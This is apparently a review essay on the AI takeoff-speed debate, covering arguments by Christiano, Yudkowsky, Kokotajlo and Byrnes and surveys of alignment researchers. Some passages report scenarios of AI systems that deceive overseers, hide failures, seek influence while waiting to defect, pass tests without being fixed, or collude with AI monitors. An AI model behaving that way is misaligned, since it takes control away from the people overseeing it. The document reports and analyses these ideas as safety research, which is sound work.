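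The Flyer is a good example of this. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department to build an aeroplane, and it fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew theirs, on which they had spent about $1,000. The atomic case supports Christiano at least as much, because researchers and money entered the field soon after people understood what was at stake. Physicists announced the discovery of fission in 1939, several governments began research within a few years, and the United States spent about $2 billion on the bomb.

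Yudkowsky qualified the argument more than his tone suggests. He thought AGI might come from further work on a technology that had already made people rich, or even arrive while many were still rushing to profit from it. This seemed to him a little less like the history of technology he knew, but he admitted that historians may select the more interesting cases. He added that a crowded industry can still have a clear leader, as chipmaking does in TSMC. He refused to assume a crowded field by default, because that meant claiming to know in advance both the path to AGI and how investors would behave.

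Christiano gave his fullest answer that November, in the exchange recorded in Christiano and Yudkowsky. He argued that giant jumps are rare when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, and that many people will usually be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. He presented these as general rules about what is typical, so a few exceptions don't refute them.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream, and Christiano agreed that it did. He expected any line of research leading to world-changing AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021, when that field was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than semiconductors. He thought the winning method need not already be the most profitable one and could arrive dramatically, but the chance of it winning would attract speculative money beforehand,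 and higher stakes would attract more. He said an outsider could still beat the large laboratories, "but I'm betting against every time".

He said he would not be surprised if an industry that spends $1 billion a year went from nothing to $1 billion a year in profit. The "crazy part", he wrote in the public comments, was somebody spending $1 billion and then making $100 billion a year, let alone spending $100 million and taking over the world.

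Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't see how to reconcile this view with the software industry of 1980 to 2000, when small teams kept beating big corporations. Christiano answered that AI also needs hardware. He guessed that a year of software progress is roughly equivalent to doubling the hardware, so a clever small team would still need many processors to compete. This is a good reason to doubt that a tiny group could win, but it doesn't apply to a large laboratory that has a secret and plenty of processors.

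Christiano's rules also don't specify what counts as a field. The Wrights were obscure newcomers within transport research as a whole, but they were one of the leading teams among the handful of people seriously attempting powered flight, a small field where the rules allow jumps. Applying the rules to AGI requires deciding whether "AI research" is a single crowded field or a crowded main area surrounded by areas where almost no one works.

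### The core of generality

Yudkowsky thought the answer might lie in a neglected area because he believed intelligence has a core of generality, a mechanism of thought that works across almost all subjects once assembled. His evidence was the human brain, which evolution shaped for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but which also proved able to build nuclear plants.

Yudkowsky suggested that the parts might include perception that the mind can also use for imagining, a library of concepts, memory of events and memory of skills. In his sketch, adding the ability to reflect on all of these produces a general thinker. If the last part completes the mechanism, an AI that lacks it could closely resemble AGI without having a comparable range of abilities.

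Yudkowsky thought the AI systems of 2021 lacked the core. Developers train these systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. He thought this process memorises a great many shallow patterns, and that this was why systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could cover a wide range of topics without understanding them deeply. For Christiano's forecast to come true, shallow systems would have to be general enough to transform the economy, and to keep transforming it for years before anybody found the core. Yudkowsky said this was one specific possibility, but that nothing forced it to happen.

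In November Yudkowsky described the core as a substance, G, that brains produce, and said it takes a large amount of G to do anything better than a specialist. For almost all of human history, an investor who wanted faster animals would have backed cheetahs, because people could not outrun one until they built machines. He suggested that investors might similarly fund specialised AI while the line of research that leads to AGI looks unprofitable.

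Christiano objected that the line of AI systems leading to AGI will be mediocre before it is great, and that even a mediocre version would be extremely valuable for speeding up research. The cheetah comparison has no parallel to this, since no early human could help evolution design better animals. Yudkowsky replied that by the time AI can replace people at designing robots, the world is about to end or has already ended. They disagreed about how much useful research an AI could do before it had enough general intelligence to be dangerous.

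Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked how big the decisive improvement would have to be. Yudkowsky had been drafting a story in which Google publishes a technique that makes training very large networks ten times as fast, but he was now revising it so that the technique looks like only a 20% improvement. Another project then adapts the technique, suddenly enabling an AI to learn continuously from its own experience. He wrote that a gear gets added and things start to happen, perhaps slowly at first, with people pushing the system along. He contrasted this with a dial that somebody turns up by 50% every year.

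This picture is coherent and explains how a leap could follow from a discovery that seems minor, but it is very hard to check beforehand. Christiano asked whether the curves relating an AI's size to its performance would look unusual when a system reached the core. Yudkowsky said the decisive technology might show no big jump on existing tasks and might do well first on tasks few people were measuring.

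### The view since 2021

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement to the book, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They accept that the length of task AI can complete has grown along a fairly smooth exponential curve, but reply that smooth growth can have dramatic results. They suggest that a dozen things could be the missing piece, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

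They also note that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years up to GPT-4. A thousandfold is roughly five quadruplings. Models became much more useful over that period, but none of those steps set one AI apart from the rest as humans are set apart from other animals. This is mild evidence against the idea that size alone will get AI past the threshold, though the two also allow that getting there may take a new design and another decade of research.

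The supplement gives takeoff speed a smaller role than the older debate did. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their main conclusion, that building superintelligence would kill everyone, requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. They call a fast takeoff "decently likely" and treat it as a reason to act soon. This is more a change of emphasis than a retreat, since Yudkowsky had already said in 2021 that everyone would die in Christiano's scenario too.

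Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, still centres his forecast on a sudden leap. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that the danger comes from a different, more brain-like kind of AI. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it must fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes.

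Yudkowsky guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI of human ability from scratch. He thinks the discovery of the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. Once that AI does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, which would take zero to two years.

He gives a new reason for such a short interval. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself, and nobody would pay it much attention until it could do things that language models can't. By then, he argues, most of the work would be finished. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't base his argument on AI improving itself, because he thinks an AI good enough at AI research will already be past the critical stage.

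Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs with extreme profit potential are rare. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are weak examples against Christiano, because he expects jumps where the stakes are low and few people are working on the problem.

A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* raises a harder objection. The first brain-like AIs will probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Someone with a huge data centre could run one more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and could use it to automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make the transition more gradual still. Byrnes doubts that such combinations would help, and he sees nothing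 that would hold the new method back for long once it began to work. The objection is good, but it assumes that the owners of the data centres will back an unproven method, and Yudkowsky's argument about secrets was that they might not.

Byrnes has since softened his account of language models. Liron Shapira, who interviewed him in 2025, summarized his position in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*: language models would plateau before becoming truly dangerous. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from February 2026, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". He said that chess programs keep getting better at chess, and that language models may also keep improving while always falling short of the brain in certain respects. He supposed he would have been surprised by how much they could already do, but thought they still struggled with problems far from anything people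 had written down.

In his 2025 post, he stated these limits more concretely. He expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. He also expected that they would never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, a demanding test that hardly any people could pass.

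## Positions in between: continuous but fast, and continuous but still dangerous

The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky involves several beliefs, which readers have often treated as a single disagreement. Whether AI progress breaks from its earlier trend is a separate question from how fast AI improves. If the trend is steep enough, AI can go from mediocre to superhuman in a year or two without any project jumping far ahead of the rest.

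In 2019, one researcher trying to correct misreadings of the continuous view used image generation as an example. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, which learn by having two neural networks compete, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Progress was very quick, but no project suddenly moved far ahead. Researchers made small improvements to each other's methods and used more computing power.

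Separating the two questions gives four combinations:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Economic growth reaches rates nobody has seen before. Several projects have similar systems, and life changes from month to month. | AI improves over decades. People are used to each generation of systems by the time the next arrives. |
| **Discontinuous** | Life looks ordinary until one project has a system far beyond all others, which soon becomes superhuman. | One project makes a surprising jump, perhaps to human level, but further progress is hard. Others have years to study and copy the result. |

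Christiano's "slow" takeoff is continuous and fast, while Yudkowsky's is discontinuous and fast. Hardly anyone in the dispute defended a jump followed by slow progress, but it is a coherent possibility. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth (2021) allow for it by asking separately whether AI capabilities will jump around human level and whether AI that improves AI will eventually cause an intelligence explosion. The explosion could come years after the jump, or not at all.

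In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares a continuous but fast takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. The face is continuous, since every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was discussing Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

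When takeoff starts is a separate question from how fast it goes. If superintelligence takes three times as much computation to train as the first AI able to transform the economy, developers who triple their computing power every year would build it one year after that first AI, with no jump in progress. The gap would be the same whether the first AI arrived in 2029 or 2060.

### Where the positions differ

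Both camps expected an intelligence explosion, but Martin argued in 2020 that they differ in how they think progress speeds up on the way to it. In Bostrom's model, progress speeds up suddenly at human level and again at crossover. In the continuous alternative, progress is already accelerating before human level, so AI reaches that level sooner if the research is equally hard in both cases.

One reader doubted that continuity was a real property of events, arguing that every change is smooth when seen closely enough, and that the whole passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is a single jump on the timescale of evolution. Martin answered that the word is more useful for predicting than for describing the past, because it concerns whether AI will follow the trends people can already see.

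The table below combines Martin and Eth's classification with *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that adds a row for Kokotajlo:

| | Large changes before the critical point | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | One project far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo (one of several scenarios) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
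| Hanson | Yes | Probably not | No | No |

Hanson's row shows that a "slow" takeoff can still be fast. As Martin and Eth read him, he expects no discontinuity or explosion, but an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

### Foresight, correction and a single winner

Another post from 2020 discussed how these distinctions affect whether people will see AGI coming in time to respond, whether they can correct mistakes along the way, and whether one company or government will gain a lead that nobody can counter.

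A jump would be a warning, though perhaps too late to help. Fast continuous progress would also alarm people. Slow continuous progress might give the least warning, since people could get used to each change and not notice how far AI had advanced. Once alarmed, people would need calendar time to act. But on a continuous path, they could use systems slightly short of AGI to do safety research and fix mistakes, so they could get much more done in a few months than they can now.

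A sudden jump in AI capabilities would affect who gains a decisive lead only if it came at AGI or shortly before. Even without a jump, a company might gain such a lead if takeoff lasted only a few months and the company could keep its work secret for that long.

Continuity matters most for the choice of safety methods. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, older systems can help supervise newer ones, even if the whole sequence takes only months. A large jump would leave the older system too far behind to supervise the newer one. Martin nevertheless thought calendar time mattered more overall. Another researcher disagreed, arguing that discontinuities determine which research can work at all. That seems right for technical research, though governments can't speed up their decisions as easily.

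The researcher who used the image-generation example was fairly optimistic that developers could correct mistakes by shutting down misbehaving systems as they appeared, and thought a failure might resemble a bad software release, such as Windows Vista. Critics replied that a misaligned AI too weak to win alone has good reason to wait. If the usual training methods keep producing such systems, most AIs could end up misaligned, including those meant to catch the others. Each new system would earn its owner money and add only a little danger, so companies would keep deploying them.

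The optimist answered that some attempts to rebel would fail before any succeeded, and that developers would learn from the failures. But developers might not find a real fix after an early failure, and might only make the next system better at passing their tests.

### Can one project win without a leap?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could take over the world even in a gradual takeoff, contrary to what many people thought. He assumed that Christiano was right to expect something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Even so, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over, whether or not it did.

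He started from military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of three years should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and about four months when it is 100 times as fast.

At the ordinary pace, a one-year lead amounts to one year of progress, which is seldom decisive. When progress is ten times as fast, the same lead amounts to ten ordinary years. At thirty times, it amounts to thirty, which meets Kokotajlo's threshold even though the leader never jumped above the trend.

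Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. Investors or a parent company could support it for a few years, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

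Christiano replied that hoarding technology is expensive, because a project that sells its technology can use the money to buy computers and other people's inventions. In such a fast-growing economy, he argued, a rival relying on last year's investment would soon be comparatively poor. He agreed that a major state might pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project.

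Other readers attacked the historical comparison. The 30-year figure came from great powers, which already made up a large part of the world economy, while a project spending $1 billion a year was about a hundred-thousandth of that economy and would need some seventeen doublings to match it. Kokotajlo pointed to Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled the country three years later. But Cortés had thousands of local allies, so his case is weaker evidence about technology than it seems. And the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan, yet the war still ended in political defeat.

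Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Suppose, for example, that knowledge doubles every year, and the leader has 200 ideas while its rival has 100. The leader is one year ahead. If both keep all their ideas secret, five years later they have 6,400 and 3,200. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 3,200, but the leader is still one year ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while the time between them stays the same.

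Now suppose most discoveries are public. Both projects gain 9,000 ideas from the common pool, while the leader finds another 1,000 by itself and the rival finds 500. The leader now has 10,200 ideas and the rival has 9,600. The leader is 600 ideas ahead, but if the rival's knowledge still doubles every year, the rival will reach the leader's current total in about a month. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind pushing both cars.

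The one-year lead in the earlier example is therefore worth thirty ordinary years only if it lasts, and faster progress tends to shorten it. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. He still thought a single winner was possible, for instance if one company did 30% of the important research or took control of a government through lobbying and persuasion. But this argument for a single winner is weaker, because its proponents have to explain how one company gained so much of the research or influence.

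### Disaster without a leap

Christiano thought a continuous takeoff could still be dangerous. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two ways people could lose control of the future even if no single AI takes everyone by surprise.

The slower scenario begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them work out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap because it is very good at pursuing measurable goals by trial and error. A police force run by AI might make citizens feel safe by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies might raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

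People would notice some of this and choose better measures, which would work for a while. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to correct without more AI, which would be pursuing measurable goals of its own. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

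Christiano discussed this on AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research. He compared the AIs to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. In his scenario, people by then have no alternative to the AIs, which are powerful enough to stop anyone from reversing the change.

The more violent version concerns AI that seeks influence for its own sake. Developers train AI by searching for systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well to gain more of it. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Because developers modify successful systems gradually, developers might settle on the right goals before any system was sophisticated enough to deceive them. But many different goals give an AI a reason to seek influence, and the intended goal is a narrow target.

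The influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as that was useful. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause some of them to fail, adding to the disruption and causing others to fail. Once people could no longer recover from these failures, the systems would have no more reason to cooperate. Small failures might give warning, but Christiano thought that if people dealt with them well, there might be no medium-sized ones to prompt a stronger response.

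This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds, except that in Christiano's scenario the AIs are already running much of the economy when their behavior changes. Christiano added that faster progress would make both problems worse, and that in a fast enough takeoff they would occur inside a laboratory instead of across society.

The violent version is easier to test, because researchers can look for deception and influence-seeking in AI systems. The slow version is hard to distinguish from ordinary institutional failure, and Christiano admitted that in the short term it might look much like corporate lobbying. The slow version also requires companies and states to keep handing over control despite visible problems, so it depends heavily on how strongly they compete. In a survey discussed in the next section, researchers gave each version about as much weight as the classic sudden takeover.

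### The distinctions in recent work

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), separates continuity from speed. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI improves fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort, but it doesn't assume that AI improves smoothly over calendar time. If AI takes over the research, effort could rise enormously within months, and progress could be very fast without violating the assumption.

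The plan uses AI to help people judge the work of more capable systems and to monitor those systems once they are in use. It also addresses the critics' old worry about misaligned supervisors by requiring a developer who relies on AI monitors to show that the monitors would not collude with the system they are watching.

A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, still teaches the difference between slow and fast takeoff, using Martin and Eth's graphs. In its slow scenario, output might grow by 10 to 30% a year before accelerating further, which would leave time to adjust safety measures. The upper end of that range is well above the 19% annual growth needed for Christiano's four-year doubling, so even the textbook's slow scenario could be an upheaval.

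In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss the danger of gradual change. They describe a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, which widens whenever AI improves faster than control does, with or without an abrupt jump. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure AI's capabilities or people's control over them, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety.

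## What alignment researchers believed: the surveys of 2020 and 2021

By 2020, most alignment researchers thought a sudden takeover by a single AI was only a modest part of the danger. The best evidence is two surveys, from August 2020 and May 2021. Neither included a question about takeoff, so the extent of support for Yudkowsky's view has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

### Which disaster researchers expected

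For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. Some worked independently, and the rest worked at organisations such as MIRI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In the scenario called "Superintelligence", a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. Two more were Christiano's gradual failures, one with AIs that seek influence and one with AIs that pursue measurable goals. The last two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. The survey also included an option for other scenarios.

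The median share of the danger assigned to each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence", the classic scenario, ran from 5% to 20%, so about three quarters of respondents gave it 20% or less. The median estimate of the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI was 10%. Multiplying the medians suggests, roughly, that a typical respondent gave the classic scenario about a 1% chance of happening.

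Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year of work on AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these respondents may have come to think some other disaster would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible.

Respondents rated Christiano's scenarios no more likely than the older one. Researchers who had abandoned Yudkowsky's view had not necessarily adopted Christiano's, and many worried about war, misuse, or a scenario nobody had written up. Misaligned AI was still the main concern, and respondents gave the first three scenarios a median combined probability of 50%.

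Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (numbers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

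These numbers are a poor measure of belief in a sudden takeoff, because the "Superintelligence" scenario also requires the AI to be alone and hostile. A respondent who expected a sudden takeoff but thought the winning project would use its AI to seize power would have chosen misuse. One who expected a sudden takeoff to go well couldn't have said so, since every question assumed a catastrophe. Christiano also thought the failures he described could happen inside a laboratory if progress were fast enough, so a high number for them doesn't show that a respondent expected gradual change.

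The scenarios also overlapped. At least a few of the people who chose "other" described variations on the first three. A reader complained that the survey's category of catastrophes due to AI covered both using AI too much and using it too little, and the team agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. Schuett advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and treat them as indications of what people found plausible.

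### How worried they were

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a shorter survey from 3 to 26 May 2021. His *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports 44 replies from about 117 people, or 38%. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He relied on a contact to pass the survey on to people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

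He asked respondents how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent answered 1.9% and 2%, and another answered 98% and 96%.

The second of these worked at MIRI. At FHI, at least four people gave answers at or very near 10% for both questions, while one technical researcher answered 20% and 40%. A technical researcher at CHAI answered 10% and 15%, and one at OpenAI answered 25% and 30%. These answers fit MIRI's reputation as the most pessimistic of these groups, but only 27 people named an employer, five of them at MIRI and none at DeepMind.

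In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Of the technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five, 11 out of 19 (58%) gave a probability above 10%, as did 10 out of 15 (67%) of the technical researchers alone. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, and that his prediction had been too confident anyway.

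The result is very sensitive to the cutoff, though. At least two of the technical researchers answered exactly 10%, so if he had written "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", the figure for technical researchers would have been 80%.

Both questions measure pessimism, not belief in a sudden takeoff. The gradual failures Christiano described would count in full towards the second question. The 2020 survey had a median of 10%, while Bensinger's medians were 20% and 30%. This is surprising because the 2020 survey covered existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, which ought to be more likely than the narrower outcomes Bensinger described. The surveys differed in both their samples and their definitions, so it isn't clear which explains the gap.

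### Odds on takeoff itself

The only direct estimates come from individuals, mostly in the comments under the 2021 debate. Christiano gave a fast takeoff, as defined by his growth test, about a 30% chance. Kokotajlo gave a fast takeoff in the ordinary sense about a 70% chance, and said he would raise that to about 85% under Christiano's test.

Kokotajlo's number rises because a gradual takeoff must meet many conditions to pass the test. Bensinger listed several, based on his understanding of Yudkowsky's view. AI able to transform the economy must be possible some years before superintelligence, and it mustn't speed up research so much that superintelligence arrives within four years. People must also choose to build it and find ways to profit from it on a large scale, and regulators must let them. If any of these conditions fails, output doesn't complete its four-year doubling in time. Bensinger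 concluded that Yudkowsky would put the chance of a slow takeoff far below 30%, and Yudkowsky replied, "Affirmed."

| | Sudden or fast | Gradual or slow | What the odds refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 30% | 70% | The growth test |
| Kokotajlo | 70% | 30% | The ordinary sense |
| Kokotajlo | 85% | 15% | The growth test |
| Yudkowsky, as another commenter guessed | 80% | 5% | The ordinary sense, with 15% for "something else" |

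Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus held a view close to Christiano's. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, they gave his version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance in early 2022, about four percentage points lower than before the debate.

Kokotajlo was surprised by Christiano's 30% probability of a fast takeoff, which he had missed or forgotten, and wrote that they disagreed much less than he had thought. They were still far apart, however, since Kokotajlo's own probability on the same test was 85%.

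Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed partly because they had different views on when AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff was hard to reconcile with AGI being less than ten years away, because the industry wouldn't have time to mature and output wouldn't have time to double. Christiano largely agreed. If AGI were ten years away, he too expected a very fast takeoff, with a median of perhaps a year, but he didn't think the arguments for such short timelines justified giving them even a 20% probability.

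Many people in the field now expect AGI roughly that soon. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of jobs better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2033. Someone who accepted Christiano's reasoning in 2021 and now expects AGI around 2033 should expect a faster takeoff than Christiano did in 2021.

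In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could fill nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly outdoes the best human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten. He also thinks AI will probably surpass the best human minds before the economy has finished absorbing human-level AI. That could well count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even if AI never improved in a sudden jump.

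### Surveys since then

No later survey repeats the 2020 list of scenarios. The nearest equivalent on takeoff is a set of interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted in August and September 2025 and reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers, mostly from the leading AI companies and universities, and 25 agreed to take part. Of the 25, only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

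Most of them described a path there that was closer to Christiano's view. Seventeen described a progression in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of the research, and finally runs the whole cycle by itself. They disagreed about whether small improvements would be enough. Researchers at the companies mostly thought so, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough, or what one company researcher called a "quantum leap".

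Yudkowsky believed that an insight was missing and that an explosion would soon follow its discovery, but a person can hold the first belief without the second. The academics saw a need for a breakthrough but were also the more sceptical group about explosive growth, so they can't be counted as agreeing with him. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment, half expected companies to keep AI of this kind for internal use, in which case even smooth progress could look sudden to outsiders.

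AI researchers in general are less convinced that there will be an explosion at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a series of large surveys that asked about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of that point was 20%, and it has stayed fairly stable across the surveys. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected such an explosion, so they agreed with each other on this question more than with most AI researchers.

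The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in May and June 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in its rapid one AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. The scenarios specify only how capable AI is by 2030, so the rapid one is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden takeoff.

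### Who replies, and whom they listen to

In February 2026, the 59 leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, well above the expert panel's 10%, even though the panel was assuming rapid progress. The two groups were judging different outcomes, since people can lose control of the future without dying, but selection must also explain some of the gap, because people who think the danger is small rarely make a career of working on it. In a survey from 2012 to 2014 that Alexander describes in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 20%, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

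Some people also refuse to take part because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he read the questions and declined because many were written from the point of view of people worried about existential risk. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. This shows that few people quit partway, but it doesn't count those who, like Dietterich, never started.

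The surveys of 2020 and 2021 had higher response rates but far fewer respondents. In a field this small, a few prominent figures can easily influence most of the others, and 75 replies are much weaker evidence if many respondents got their views from the same two or three people.

The respondents showed little sign of deferring to Yudkowsky. If they had been, the classic scenario would have stood out, and 69% of them would not have lowered their estimate of it. They may have been deferring to somebody else, since almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years, and two of the five scenarios came from a single essay by Christiano. But his scenarios did not come out ahead, as they should have if respondents were deferring to him. The answers were also spread so widely that there was little agreement for deference to explain.

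The worry that respondents agreed for reasons other than shared evidence is more serious in the later results. Participants in the 2025 interviews said that their colleagues tended to think as they did. Those at the companies attributed their confidence to watching AI improve from close by, which would be shared evidence. They also mentioned that believers leave universities to join the companies, and sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. In 2026, 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their outlook and had recommended memos in which influential people argued for this. The organisers thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

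Rafael Harth asked people who had read the 2021 debate to place themselves on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky). Among 35 replies, the median rose from 5 before reading to 7 afterwards. The shift may only reflect whose arguments people had just read, since Yudkowsky had done most of the arguing while Christiano had mainly tried to pin down what they disagreed about.

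One reader said the new arguments made Yudkowsky's view seem somewhat better on the merits, but his overall confidence in it fell because he had expected a stronger case from someone of Yudkowsky's standing. A survey could show how much of the field's opinion depends on deference to others by asking respondents to rate their confidence twice, first based only on their own reading of the arguments and then after allowing for what others think.

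## The leap from chimpanzees to humans

Christiano thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument for a sudden leap in AI, and several readers moved towards the gradual view because of his answer to it. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a response to his essay, describes the comparison as the evidence people usually give for a discontinuous takeoff. The argument has four premises:

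1. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar. They have the same main parts, and the human brain is three or four times as large.
2. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, which is about 1% of the time that animals have existed.
3. Humans have vastly more power over the world. There are at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, living in African forests, while eight billion people occupy every continent and a few have walked on the Moon.
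4. The difference in power comes mainly from the difference in brains.

If all four premises are true, a small change in the design of a mind can greatly increase its abilities, and the same might happen in AI. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, so the argument also assumes that this ancestor was about as capable as a chimpanzee. Hardly anyone disputes this assumption or the first three premises. Researchers disagree about the fourth premise and about whether AI developers are in the same position as evolution.

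### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano answered that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees that were good at science. The abilities that make humans powerful, such as designing tools and passing on knowledge, have little to do with the problems a chimpanzee faces, so simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them. Selection pressures also shift over time, and these abilities could improve very quickly once our ancestors' way of life began to reward them.

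Christiano replied to the objection that natural selection always favours fitness, and that the species that took over the world must have been very fit. He argued that selection can't look ahead to what will help an animal's distant descendants, and that it acts mostly on individuals, who gain much less from intelligence than the group does. For example, someone who teaches a neighbour's child helps the group but has hardly any more children as a result.

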